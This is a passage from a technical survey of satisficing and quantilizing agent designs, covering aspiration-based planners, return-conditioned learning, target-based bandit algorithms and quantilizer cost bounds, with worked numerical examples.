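The planner could keep the target away from the ends of each action's interval by rescaling it into the interval instead of clipping it, but the result would vary more. Suppose an agent can buy zero or one apple on each of two days and wants one in total. With clipping, it buys one apple on one of the days and none on the other. With rescaling, it flips a coin on the first day, still has a target of half an apple on the second, and flips again. It ends up with zero, one or two apples with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The group preferred clipping because rescaling adds this variation even in very simple environments.

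The maximum also affects targets that lie at neither end of the range. For example, a coin flip might decide whether the robot finds a grocer open, where it can buy 0 to 100 apples, or a wholesaler, where it can buy 0 to 900. Before the flip, the range for the expected number of apples is 0 to 500. A target of 50 is a tenth of the way up that range, so the robot aims for 10 apples at the grocer and 90 at the wholesaler, although it could have bought 50 at either. The rescaling makes the agent aim for more wherever more is possible, which nobody asked it to do.

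### Using moderate policies instead

The proof requires two policies whose expected totals lie on either side of the target, and those totals must be computed for every state and action. These reference policies mark the ends of the range. The proof doesn't use the fact that V_max is a maximum, so the planner works just as well with moderate reference policies. In the shop example, "buy nothing" and "buy 100 apples" would give a range of 0 to 100 at both the grocer and the wholesaler, and the robot would aim for 50 at each.

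Dima and colleagues (2024) build this freedom into the planner. The range between the reference policies always lies inside the true feasible range, so any target within it is feasible. To compute this range, the agent runs the same backward calculation but uses the action each reference policy would take instead of searching for the largest or smallest value, so it only needs to average.

For the apple trip, the reference policies can be "stay home" and "walk and buy one pack", with both buying one pack if they ever reach the market. They average 0 and 3 apples, which shows that 2.5 is feasible without computing a maximum. The planner can then mix staying home and walking as before. It can also use the bus, which now counts as exactly 2 apples because both reference policies would buy one pack on arrival. Taking the bus half the time and walking half the time averages 2.5 apples, and the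 robot never buys two packs under either mix.

These reference policies wrongly exclude a household's request for 5 apples. Their range is 0 to 3, but the robot could average 5 by walking and buying two packs two-thirds of the time. The agent can't tell whether a target outside the reference range is feasible. To certify 5, the designer needs a reference policy that averages at least 5 out of a possible 6, so moderate reference policies are suitable only for moderate targets.

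With moderate reference policies, a clipped target leads the agent to follow one of these policies for the rest of the task, and the designer can inspect them beforehand. The action the agent takes before it starts following that policy is less constrained. Suppose the robot could also strip a neighbour's orchard of 300 apples. Neither reference policy would do this, so the starting range is still 0 to 3. But stripping the orchard qualifies as an over-achieving action, and a robot that does it with probability 1/120 and otherwise stays home averages 2.5 apples. To exclude this action from the candidates, the designer needs separate safety criteria for choosing actions.

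### Several metrics at once

A household usually cares about more than the number of apples. Suppose it also cares about how much it spends, and that a pack costs €2 and a bus ticket costs €1. Each policy now has two averages, apples and euros spent. Walking and buying one pack gives (3, 2), and taking the bus and buying one pack gives (2, 2.33). The feasible set becomes a polygon instead of an interval, or a many-sided solid if there are more metrics, and it can have very many corners.

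Dima and colleagues prove that the exact set is the smallest convex shape containing the averages of all deterministic policies, and their proof shows that each corner maximizes some weighted sum of the metrics. In the apple trip, the polygon has four corners. One comes from taking the bus and buying one pack, a policy that maximizes, for instance, the money spent minus €0.90 for each apple brought home. An agent that computes the exact set therefore has to solve many maximization problems, some of them for goals that nobody holds. *[Aspiration-based designs] Outlook*, the group's earlier sketch of the multi-metric planner, still did this in part, since each of its reference policies maximized a linear combination of the metrics.

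The 2024 version accepts any d + 1 reference policies for d metrics, as long as their averages span a simplex (a triangle when d = 2). For apples and euros, the policies could be staying home, walking to buy one pack and taking the bus to buy one pack. Their triangle contains the point (2.5, 2), which has weights of 1/18, 11/18 and 6/18, so an average of 2.5 apples for €2 is feasible. Again, no reference policy buys two packs. The bus policy is still a corner of the exact polygon, because a policy that is moderate in the number of apples can be extreme in another direction.

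The target can also be a set of acceptable averages. The paper's example is a total of ten apples and oranges for at most €1 apiece. In each state, the planner considers one candidate action chosen freely from all the actions, and one more for each corner of the reference simplex. It shifts a copy of the target set into each candidate's simplex and shrinks the copy if it doesn't fit. It then randomizes among the candidates, giving the freely chosen one as much probability as possible while keeping the average inside the original target. Once the next state is known, it shifts and shrinks the set again.

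These steps also use optimizers. Small linear programs find the least shrinking and the best mixing probabilities. The project's working hypothesis allows them because they maximize over probabilities and set sizes, not over what happens in the world.

Metrics can represent events as well as quantities. If a metric is 1 when the task ends with tea on the table and 0 otherwise, its average is the probability of tea. A designer can then ask for at least a 95% chance of tea and at most a 1% chance of a broken vase, and the same algorithm applies if some policy achieves both.

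With a single metric, the procedure can make a satisficer reject a maximum it originally accepted. Suppose the household asks for at least 2 apples on average, so the target runs from 2 to the maximum of 6, and the reference policies are the two extreme ones. If the robot takes the bus, the target shrinks to the bus's range of 2 to 4. At the market, the planner centres a range of the same width on 4.5, so the new target is 3.5 to 5.5. Buying two packs for certain now exceeds the target. Dima and colleagues note that their planner therefore avoids maximizing in more situations than an ordinary satisficer does.

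### Finding the reference policies

A designer may know suitable reference policies already, for example from what a household has done in the past. For the general case, Dima and colleagues propose a search. It starts from a point x in the target set that is known to be feasible and looks for policies whose averages surround x. It picks a direction at random and constructs a policy by backward induction, choosing in each state

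argmaxₐ (y · z) / ‖z‖

Here y is the direction, and z is the difference between the totals the agent would still collect after action a and the share of x that remains for the rest of the task. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between y and z, so the policy heads as nearly as possible in the chosen direction. After each attempt, the search computes a new direction, pointing from the policies found so far toward x. It stops when the policies' averages surround x. A linear program then selects the d + 1 policies to keep.

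The method is meant to avoid maximizers, but it finds its reference policies with an argmax. This argmax scores policies by direction and ignores distance, so it is weaker than a search for the highest total. With one metric, the only directions are up and down, and every action on the right side of the target gets the same top score. In the apple trip, "walk and buy one pack" and "walk and buy two" score the same, so which one the formula returns depends on how the programmer breaks ties. Any of the tied actions could serve as a reference, but in the one-metric case the paper uses the minimizing and maximizing policies.

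The search also needs a feasible x before it begins. Otherwise, no collection of policies will ever surround x, and the search continues without proving anything.

Dima and colleagues prove bounds on the computation an agent needs per step once it has its reference policies. If the target set is a simplex, choosing an action takes time of order d⁴|A|L, where d is the number of metrics, |A| is the number of actions and L measures the numerical precision of the linear programs. Passing the target on to the next state takes time of order d³L. Neither bound depends on the number of states.

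The number of states affects how long the preparation takes, because evaluating a policy takes time proportional to the number of possible transitions. That is as good as one could hope for when every transition matters. The apple trip has six transitions, but realistic models can have an enormous number.

It is not known how many policies the search has to try. Dima and colleagues conjecture that the average number grows in proportion to d, and they support this with simulations of branching worlds that last ten steps. Every state offers two actions and every action has two possible results, which gives about a million end states. Each step adds a random amount between 0 and 1 to each metric. The team ran 1,000 simulations for each number of metrics from one to eight, and the average number of attempts was always below 2d + 1, the figure for randomly chosen policies that scatter evenly around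 the target. However, the target was a total of 5 in every metric, which is about what an agent would collect by acting at random, so the simulations provide little evidence about targets near the edge of the feasible set.

### The group's later work

As of November 2025, the SatisfIA series had five posts, the last an appendix on the damage misaligned optimization can do. Dima and colleagues released a slightly corrected version of their paper in February 2025. Heitzig's newer papers are about a different idea, in which the agent has no target.

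Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, design a robot that tries to increase people's power, which they measure roughly by how many different goals a person could reach. Someone who can reliably reach any one of eight goals has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of power. The robot chooses each action with a probability proportional to (−Q)^(−β), where Q is the action's predicted value, which is always negative here, and β is a number the designer sets. If two actions have values of −1 and −2, the robot is twice as likely to choose the first when β is 1, and 1,024 times as likely when β is 10. Heitzig and Potham keep β finite, so that the robot doesn't always take the highest-valued action, to avoid the risks of over-optimization.

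This robot needs no feasibility interval, because it has no target that might be out of reach. Its backward calculation averages over what the robot will actually do under its own randomized policy, so it doesn't compute the robot's best possible future either. But in 2024 the project's working hypothesis was that a highly capable agent must not maximize any function of the state of the world, and human power is such a function. The newer design maximizes human power softly, and how softly depends entirely on β.

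A follow-up paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), derives much of the formula for power from a list of desirable properties. It again assumes a finite world model in which no state recurs, and it leaves large-scale estimation and empirical tests to a companion paper.

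## Learning what is achievable from experience

An agent without a world model can't calculate backward from the end of a task. It has to use experience, either its own or a record of someone else's, to estimate what is achievable. Those estimates start out wrong, and an agent that acts on them may miss its target or, worse, start maximizing.

### A fixed fraction of the range

Q-learning, a standard method for learning without a model, keeps an estimate of Q for every state and action and corrects one estimate after each step. If the agent takes action a in state s, receives a score r and arrives in state s′, it moves its estimate of Q(s, a) a little way toward

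r + maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

With enough practice the estimates approach Q*. Ordinary Q-learning therefore maximizes in every update.

In 2023, before the SatisfIA group turned to planning, an intern supervised by Heitzig spent two months adapting Q-learning to agents with targets. The first version replaces the maximum in the update with a value a fixed fraction λ of the way from the lowest Q-value in s′ to the highest. Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary Q-learning, while λ = 0 makes the agent learn to minimize. The agent takes an action whose Q-value matches the chosen value, or randomizes between the actions with the nearest Q-values above and below it.

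Setting λ = ½ produces half the achievable maximum when the agent makes only one choice, but it can produce much less when the agent makes several in a row. Suppose the agent first chooses whether to stop with nothing or continue, and then chooses between 0 and 20. It averages 20λ at the second choice, so the range at the first choice runs from 0 to 20λ, and a fraction λ of that is 20λ². With λ = ½, the agent averages 5, a quarter of the maximum. With ten such choices in a row, it would average about 0.02.

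The intern tested neural-network versions on small tasks, scaling the scores so that a maximizing policy would earn 1. The average score rose linearly with λ in a repeated bandit problem, where an agent chooses among options with unknown average rewards. The curve looked quadratic in a boat-racing task and in an empty grid that the agent had to cross, though the grid results were noisy and dropped at λ = 1, where ordinary Q-learning was itself unstable. Since the curve differs from task to task, a designer can't choose λ to hit a particular score. Setting λ < 1 guarantees only that the agent won't quite maximize, and it may still come close enough to exploit flaws in the score.

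### Passing on a target with learned values

The simplest way for an agent to keep track of a target score is to subtract whatever it has already received, but luck can put the remainder out of reach. Suppose an agent with a target of 10 has an even chance of two results from its first step. Either it earns 15 and can't lose any of it, or it earns 1 and can collect exactly 9 more. In the second case it finishes with 10, so its average across both cases is 12.5. To average 10, it would have to finish the second case with only 5, but subtraction leaves it aiming for 9 more points instead of 4.

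To fix this, the agent can rescale its target as the SatisfIA planner does, but with learned values. It learns Q for its own behaviour, along with an upper and a lower value for each action. The upper value predicts the total if the agent's next action is the one with the highest Q, and the lower value predicts the total if it is the one with the lowest. These two values replace the interval that the planner computes. If all the learned values are right, the average total matches the target.

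In the experiments, the learned Q values were inaccurate, and plain subtraction gave more stable results than rescaling. On the bandit task the values were too low, which made the agent too pessimistic about what was feasible. The intern tried to correct for this by subtracting the estimated Q of the chosen action from the current target and adding the rescaled one. Early in training the estimates were small, so this subtracted too little and left the target too high. The agent then chose maximizing actions whatever target it had started with. As it explored less later in training, it got stuck in poor strategies. A parameter ρ blended the two methods, from pure subtraction at 0 to pure rescaling at 1, and only small values worked well.

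Ordinary Q-learning can tolerate such errors because it only needs to rank the actions correctly. Suppose two actions are worth 10 and 8, and an agent estimates them at 5 and 4. A maximizer still picks the better one. An agent with a target of 9 should choose each action half the time, but with these estimates 9 seems out of reach, so it acts like a maximizer, always taking the better action and averaging 10. If it had instead overestimated the values at 20 and 16, it would have taken the worse action every time.

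In a final version, the intern separately trained two fixed-fraction agents, one with a high λ and one with a low λ, and used their values as the ends of the range. These agents serve the same purpose as the planner's moderate reference policies, and the designer can change the target without retraining. After 100,000 steps of boat racing and of the repeated bandit, both agents had settled on their final policies, but their values were still too low. The values took a million steps to improve enough for rescaling to match subtraction, so a designer who stops training when behaviour stops changing may stop too early.

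The final version still did badly in the empty grid. The intern suspected, without testing it, that the low agent had learned to stay in a corner while the high agent headed for the exit. If so, each would have had little experience of the states the other visited.

### Asking a trained policy for a score

Other methods train a network to act on a requested score without ever estimating a range. The designer labels each step of recorded episodes with the return-to-go, the score the episode earned from that step on. The network learns to predict the recorded action from the situation and this label. After training, the designer replaces the label with a requested score, and a program subtracts the score received at each step from the request. *Decision Transformer* (2021) did this with a transformer, the kind of network behind language models. Upside-down reinforcement learning, which Srivastava,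 Shyam and colleagues turned into a working algorithm in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2019), adds a time limit to the request and has the agent gather its own episodes.

A request refers to the score of one episode, not an average. The house seller from the earlier examples can average $15,250, but no single sale brings in that amount, so no record has that label.

With unlimited data, a perfectly trained network follows a formula given by Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*:

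π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

Here β is the behaviour that produced the records and g is the requested score. The policy imitates β but favours actions that led to g more often than average. The formula does not maximize anything. But if g never occurs in the records, the formula becomes zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

The policy also copies choices that succeeded only by luck. Suppose the records come from sellers who accepted or refused every offer by flipping a coin, and a new seller who requests $18,000 is offered that amount on day two. All the sellers who accepted such an offer got $18,000, and so did a third of those who refused, because they received the same offer on the last day. Three-quarters of the sellers who ended up with $18,000 had therefore accepted on day two. The trained policy copies that proportion, so it refuses a guaranteed $18,000 a quarter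 of the time.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a case with a larger loss. One action earns 0.99 for certain, and another earns 1 with a 1% chance and otherwise nothing. The agent took the gamble in every episode that scored 1, so a policy asked for 1 always gambles and averages 0.01. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which requesting a high return favours actions with the highest possible outcomes over actions with a high average. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) has a similar gambling example and shows that even infinite data doesn't help.

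Asking for 0.99 would fix the first gamble, but sometimes no request works. Suppose the only possible scores are 0 and 1, a good action succeeds 99% of the time, and a bad one succeeds 1% of the time. If the people in the records took the good action only 1% of the time, each action accounts for half of the successes, so a policy asked for 1 picks each action half the time.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a limit on how far the average score can fall short of the request:

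shortfall ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

Here ε is the largest chance that a step departs from its usual result, α is the share of recorded episodes that earned the requested score, and H is the number of steps. If nothing is random, ε is zero and the policy earns the requested score, provided that the score occurs in the records. A recorded episode with that score then shows that the target is feasible, whereas in a random world it may only reflect luck. The guarantee is weaker for rarer scores because α is smaller.

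In *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning*, Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when an agent repeats this training on its own episodes. They proved that the agent behaves near-optimally in environments close enough to deterministic. In other environments, they found examples where a tiny change to the environment abruptly changes the agent's performance.

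### Requests that exceed the data

The formula is undefined for a score outside the records, but a network always outputs some action. According to *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025), the theory covers only requests that the recorded behaviour could have achieved, and with such requests the policy does no better than the best recorded episode. For higher requests, the result depends on how the network extrapolates. In the Atari game Seaquest, the original Decision Transformer could sometimes earn scores above any in its data when prompted with them.

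Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that the achieved score typically follows the requested score up to about the best score in the data and then drops sharply. On data from a simulated walking robot in which most episodes had scored poorly, a simple network's score dropped in this way, while a Decision Transformer's held steady. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the transformer was ignoring unfamiliar requests. When they merged the request and the state into one input, so that the transformer could no longer ignore either, its score dropped too. Its steady performance was therefore not evidence that it had learned where the achievable range ends.

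A network that ignores high requests may ignore modest ones too. In *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024) found that the Decision Transformer gives very little weight to the requested score when it computes an action. They redesigned the network so that the requested score always affects the action. This cut the gap between requested and achieved scores by 54.9% in robot simulations and by 34.4% in Atari games.

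*Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) measured how closely several methods match a requested score on nine robot datasets. On a scale where a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100, the Decision Transformer missed by 21.4 points on average. Two methods that also train the network to prefer actions with high learned Q values missed by 34.2 and 32.8, because this training pushes them toward high scores whatever the request. Yang and Zhang's own method missed by 9.0. It uses learned Q values only to penalize the network when a larger request produces an action with a lower Q value.

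Yang and Zhang prove that as the request grows without limit, their policy approaches the action with the highest Q, assuming that the data cover every possible action. They count this as an advantage, since the policy doesn't become erratic when someone asks for too much. But a designer who wants a limited agent gets a maximizer if the request is too large. Yang and Zhang also train the Q function on the actions that the policy would take if the request were higher. With a large enough increase in the request, the Q function converges to the optimal Q for the behaviour that the data cover. Removing the increase made tracking worse, mostly for low requests, so even an agent that only receives modest requests benefits from a Q function trained with higher ones.

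### Where the requests come from

The procedure that issues requests to a network may maximize even though the network only follows them. In upside-down reinforcement learning, the agent keeps only its best episodes for training. Srivastava and colleagues draw each new request at random between the average score of the very best episodes and one standard deviation above it. If those episodes average 100 with a standard deviation of 10, the next requests lie between 100 and 110. As the agent improves, the requests rise. They warn that an agent trained this way may stop following low requests, which were used only at the start of training. During testing, they cap requests at an estimate of the achievable maximum, because penalties raise the score the agent still has to earn and could otherwise push it beyond what is possible.

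*Learning Relative Return Policies With Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Ashley, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2022) trained agents on requests to score more than a given amount, which is essentially a satisficer's target. In a six-armed bandit, where arm 1 always pays 1, arm 2 always pays 2 and so on, the agents mostly chose arm 6 even when a lower arm would have met the request. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, they usually scored only slightly more than requested.

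Ashley and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the training data. The bandit agents kept only their latest 100 episodes, and since the requests kept rising, high-scoring episodes gradually replaced the rest. The CartPole agents kept every episode. If this is right, the same instruction can produce a maximizer or a moderate agent depending on which episodes the designer saves.

Even without rising requests, training on episodes that met a target applies some optimization pressure. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proved that exactly copying the actions in successful episodes maximizes, to a first approximation, the improvement in the chance of success among policies within a certain distance of the original behaviour. The data determine that distance, which is small when the choice of action barely affects success.

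In Russo's example, two arms succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505, and the original policy uses them equally often. Copying the successes raises the better arm's share to 50.5% and the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005. This increase is 1% of the possible gain. But if the agent copied its own successes a hundred times in a row, the better arm's share would reach about 88%.

Russo also proves that exact copying never lowers the chance of success, but the value of this guarantee depends on how success is defined. In the choice between a certain score of 0.99 and a 1% chance of scoring 1, suppose the original policy picks each action half the time and only a score of 1 counts as success. Copying the successes doubles the success rate from 0.5% to 1%, but lowers the average score from 0.5 to 0.01. Russo warns that success thresholds can amplify the improvement but also move the policy away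 from the real objective.

### Targets that rise and fall

An agent can also learn what is feasible by trying options and adjusting its target. In his 1955 paper, Simon suggested that a person's aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find.

The economists Heinz Sauermann and Reinhard Selten developed this idea into aspiration adaptation theory in the early 1960s. As Rosenfeld and Kraus describe it in *Modeling Agents Based on Aspiration Adaptation Theory*, a person has several goals that they can't combine into one score, such as the size, price and location of a house. They rank the goals by urgency and set a level for each. They try to raise the level of the most urgent goal first, and move on to the next goal once they are satisfied. If they can't meet every level at once, they relax one.

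Rosenfeld and Kraus asked nearly 70 people how they would solve two simple optimization problems, had nearly 100 others write programs to solve them, and examined more than 100 negotiations between people. The great majority of the people and programs used key elements of the theory, even when they could have computed an optimal solution. This is good evidence that people find such methods natural, but a designer can't infer from it how far a machine using them would go.

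How close a learning agent gets to the achievable maximum depends on when it stops raising its targets. An agent that stops at targets set in advance can stay below the maximum. An agent with a single goal that keeps raising its target for as long as the next level is feasible ends up within one step of the maximum. It has run the same repeated test that turns a yes-or-no feasibility check into an optimizer, only more slowly. The theory also assumes that the agent can tell when its targets are infeasible, but a learning agent often has only a run of failures to go on, which may just be bad luck.

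### Bandits with a target

Bandit problems make it possible to study this uncertainty precisely. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018), in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, analyse an agent that gives each arm the index

n × (average reward so far − target)

where n is the number of times it has tried the arm. It always chooses the arm with the highest index. In their example, one arm has averaged 0.4 and another 0.6.

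| Arm | Tries | Average reward | Index with target 0.7 | Index with target 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 0.4 | −2.1 | 0.7 |
| B | 2 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.6 |

With a target of 0.7, neither arm is good enough, and the agent tries B, which it knows less about. With a target of 0.3, both are good enough, and it stays with A because it has more evidence for A. The agent maximizes an index, but the arm with the highest index need not have the highest reward. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi prove that if any arm's true average exceeds the target, the agent eventually always chooses such an arm, without having to find out which arm is best.

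Tamatsukuri and Takahashi also studied regret, the total reward an agent loses by not choosing the best arm every time. Without prior knowledge of the rewards, even a good learner's regret keeps growing, at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tries. They show, with some approximations, that their agent's regret stays below a fixed limit if the target lies between the true averages of the best and second-best arms. But only the best arm meets such a target, so the agent is in effect maximizing, and whoever set the target needed to know roughly how good the best two arms were.

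Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, tested what happens when no arm can meet the target. They averaged the results of 1,000 simulations in which agents chose among eight arms. Each arm paid either 1 or nothing, and its probability of paying was drawn at random between 0 and 1. An agent with a fixed target of 1.0 never stopped exploring, and its regret grew linearly.

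For example, suppose two arms average 0.8 and 0.5, and the target is 1.0. Each try then lowers the first arm's index by 0.2 on average and the second's by 0.5. The agent always picks the arm with the higher index, which keeps the two indexes roughly equal, so it tries the first arm about five times for every two tries of the second. It therefore uses the worse arm about two-sevenths of the time and loses about 0.09 per try compared with always using the better arm, however long it continues.

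Shinriki and colleagues show that ranking arms by this index is the same as ranking them by the estimate

(1 − ρ) × target + ρ × average reward so far

where ρ is the arm's share of all tries. When the agent neglects an arm, ρ shrinks and the estimate drifts back toward the target, although the agent hasn't forgotten any data. An unattainable target therefore keeps making neglected arms look promising again.

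### Lowering a target that is out of reach

Shinriki and colleagues then let the agent lower its target. When no arm's average has reached the original target, the agent does the following before each choice:

1. It finds the arm with the highest average so far, here called r_best.
2. For every other arm, with average r and n tries, it computes τ = exp(−nD), where D measures how far apart the two averages are. A τ near 1 means there is little evidence that the arm is really worse.
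3. It computes a candidate target for that arm, r_best + (r_best − r) × τ / (1 − τ).
4. It adopts the highest candidate, or the original target if that is lower.

With observed averages of 0.8 and 0.5, τ is 0.8ⁿ, where n is the number of times the agent has tried the worse arm. After two tries, the candidate target is 1.33, which is higher than the original target of 1.0, so the agent keeps the original. The target falls to about 0.84 after ten tries and to just above 0.80 after twenty, approaching the best observed average.

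In the simulations with an original target of 1.0, this adjustment gave lower regret than both a fixed target and SAT-UCB⁺, another satisficing method. Shinriki and colleagues have no proof that the adjustment is optimal, and they tested it only with arms that give a reward of 0 or 1 with fixed probabilities.

The adjustment begins by finding the best arm so far, so the satisficing agent does maximize, but only over eight averages it has already recorded. It doesn't search for new plans. The result is weaker than the planner's V_max because it shows roughly what the agent can reach and gives no upper bound on what it hasn't tried. It is unreliable even as a lower bound, since the highest of several noisy averages tends to be too high.

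It still meets the definition of an internal maximizer, and it affects behaviour more than its size suggests. Once the target sits just above the best observed average, the agent behaves like a maximizing learner: it tries another arm only when that arm might plausibly be better, and otherwise uses the one with the best average. Regret measures how far an agent falls short of always choosing the best arm, so the lower regret in the experiment means the agent with the adjusted target maximizes more successfully than the one with the fixed target.

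If the original target is modest, say 0.5, and some arm has averaged 0.8, the agent has no reason to adjust the target and can settle on any arm above 0.5. The maximization affects its choices only while the target seems out of reach. A run of bad luck can make an achievable target seem out of reach, but the agent starts again from the original target at each step, so it can recover from a mistaken adjustment.

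Removing the search for the best arm would not necessarily make the agent more moderate. The agent could instead lower its target by 0.05 whenever every arm has clearly failed to reach it. It would stop at the first target that some arm reaches, and only arms within 0.05 of the best can reach that target. It would therefore find a nearly maximal option without comparing the arms with one another. To keep the agent moderate, a designer could have it drop straight to a much lower target, chosen in advance, that many arms are likely to meet.

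## Sampling from ordinary behaviour instead of searching

A designer who sets a modest target in advance must guess which scores many options will reach. A quantilizer avoids guessing because its target is a rank among ordinary actions instead of a score. Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the design in a 2016 workshop paper, *Quantilizers*, which MIRI's *New paper* summarizes.

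The designer supplies a base distribution of ordinary actions, and the agent picks at random from the top fraction q of that distribution, ranked by proxy score. Each action above the cut-off gets its base probability divided by q, each action below it gets zero, and an action that straddles it gets the remaining probability.

Suppose 70% of house sellers take the first offer, which averages $15,000. Another 25% hold out for $18,000 on day one and accept anything on day two, averaging $16,000. The remaining 5% follow the best policy, which averages $16,667. The top tenth of sellers consists of the 5% who follow the best policy and another 5% who hold out. A 0.1-quantilizer therefore uses each of these two policies half the time and averages $16,333. With q = 1, it would imitate the sellers as a whole and average $15,333. With q = 0.05, it would always follow the best policy, as a maximizer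 would.

### Why the expected cost is bounded

Taylor's guarantee is about harm that the proxy score leaves out. Let γ(a) be the base probability of action a, Q(a) the quantilizer's probability, and c(a) the hidden cost, which is never negative. The proof starts from a cap on how often the quantilizer takes any action:

Q(a) ≤ γ(a) / q

Above the cut-off the two sides are equal, and below it the left side is zero. The action at the cut-off also obeys the cap, because the actions at or above the cut-off have a total base probability of at least q. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

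Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a) c(a)

The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. If one in a million ordinary actions causes a disaster, at most one in 10,000 of a 0.01-quantilizer's actions will. It reaches that rate if all the disastrous actions score in the top 1%.

Taylor also proved that quantilizing is optimal under this kind of limit. Suppose the designer knows nothing about the hidden cost and wants the agent's expected cost to be at most 1/q times the base's, whatever the cost function is. Then the agent can't take any action more than 1/q times as often as the base does, since all the cost might come from that action. To maximize its expected proxy score under this cap, the agent should give the best action as much probability as the cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to one, which makes it a quantilizer.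 A quantilizer thus behaves as if it had solved a maximization problem, although it can choose its action by drawing samples and ranking them.

The guarantee assumes that hidden effects are mostly bad. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines other cases. If hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or arbitrarily bad, only exact imitation of the base has any guarantee. If hidden losses are limited but hidden gains are not, either imitation or plain maximization has a better guarantee than quantilizing.

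A related problem arises if ordinary actions often do great harm and equally great good. The harms and benefits may cancel out in the base distribution, but a quantilizer could make the harms a hundred times as frequent without doing the same for the benefits.

### Finding the cut-off by sampling

A 0.01-quantilizer can choose an action without knowing the highest achievable score. It can draw 1,000 actions from the base distribution, score each one and pick at random from the ten best. It needs about 100 draws for each acceptable action, but a single batch of 100 would be unreliable because 37% of such batches contain nothing from the true top 1%.

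The cap still holds exactly if the agent estimates the cut-off this way. An action's chance of selection is at most its expected number of appearances among the 1,000 draws divided by ten, or 100 times its base probability. An unlucky batch may lead to a worse choice, but the cap holds on average over batches.

Errors in the base distribution are more serious. The agent will usually sample from a learned model of what people do. If people take some action one time in a million but the model produces it one time in 10,000, the quantilizer could take it one time in 100, which is 10,000 times as often as people do.

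Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied a version with a fixed score as the threshold. Their agent wanders at random until it has visited every state, then picks one at random from those whose observed reward reached the threshold, and stays there. Suppose 101 states reach the threshold, 100 because they deserve a high reward and one because its sensor is faulty. The agent ends up in the faulty state with probability 1/101, while a maximizer would always go there if the faulty reading were the highest. If the designer sets the threshold so high that only the faulty state reaches it, this agent always goes there too.

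Another variant picks at random among actions whose scores are within, say, 5% of the maximum. This agent has to know the maximum. It also loses the cap, because if one exploit scores far above everything else, it is the only action within 5% of the maximum, and the agent always takes it.

Whether sampling can replace search depends on the base distribution. Suppose people operate a robot with a joystick and manage to make coffee half the time. All of the top quarter of their attempts succeed, so a 0.25-quantilizer makes coffee every time. It doesn't need an optimizer because people have already worked out roughly how to make coffee. But if the base distribution consists of random motor commands, nearly every draw fails. Then q would have to be astronomically small, the cap would be useless, and the agent would need an optimizer to find any successful action.

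### A quantilizer as an optimizer with 6.6 bits

One objection to quantilizers is that they perform about as well as a perfect optimizer whose output is limited to log₂(1/q) bits. For q = 0.01 this is 6.6 bits, enough to choose one item from a list of 100. If safety researchers already doubt that limiting an AI's output makes it safe, quantilizing might seem to add nothing.

The argument has two directions. First, suppose a fixed pseudo-random program generates a numbered list of strategies from the base distribution. About one in 100 is in the top 1%, so the first 512 almost certainly include one that the quantilizer would accept. An optimizer that can output nine bits can specify any of these 512. It picks the best, so it almost certainly does at least as well as the worst strategy that the quantilizer would accept. The optimizer also needs some fixed number of bits to describe the program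 and the instruction to run the chosen strategy.

Second, suppose an optimizer picks the best strategy it can describe in n bits. If the base distribution gives that strategy a probability of at least 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺ᶜ⁾ for some constant c, a quantilizer with q = 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺ᶜ⁾ performs at least as well. The optimizer's strategy has enough probability to fill the top fraction q by itself, so everything in that fraction scores at least as high.

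This second direction requires a base distribution that favours strategies with short descriptions, and one based on records of human behaviour may not. A short program that nobody would run may have a base probability of zero. The constant c also matters, because if it is 20, matching an optimizer with 6.6 bits requires a q about a million times smaller than 0.01, which raises the cap from 100 to about 100 million. The equivalence is useful for large numbers of bits but gives little information at q = 0.01.

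The equivalence also applies only to scores, not to how the agent chooses or how much harm it does. Selecting one of 128 things people might do is very different from selecting one of 128 programs written by an adversary, though both take seven bits of selection. The argument does show that q measures how much selection the agent applies. Each halving of q adds one bit, so an agent with a q of one in a trillion applies about 40 bits, which is a lot of optimization regardless of how the agent achieves it.

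### When ordinary behaviour includes optimizers

A satisficer might meet its target by building a maximizer to do the work. MIRI points out that a quantilizer can avoid this if such delegation is very unlikely under the base distribution, but delegation may not be that rare. In the house-sale example, the 5% of sellers who follow the best policy may have got their acceptance prices from pricing software that runs the full backward calculation. The quantilizer would then follow the software's plan half the time at q = 0.1 and always at q = 0.05, without doing the calculation itself.

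Suppose one person in 1,000 would hand a task to a maximizer, and doing so gets the highest scores. A 0.01-quantilizer then hands over the task one time in ten. If the share of people who delegate rises to one in 100, the quantilizer does it every time, even though the designer has changed nothing. Designers could use older records or filter out the delegated cases, but only if they can recognize delegation.

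Giving every option equal weight instead of sampling from human behaviour doesn't help either, since the power-seeking results in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) also cover quantilizers with a uniform base distribution.

### Plans with many steps

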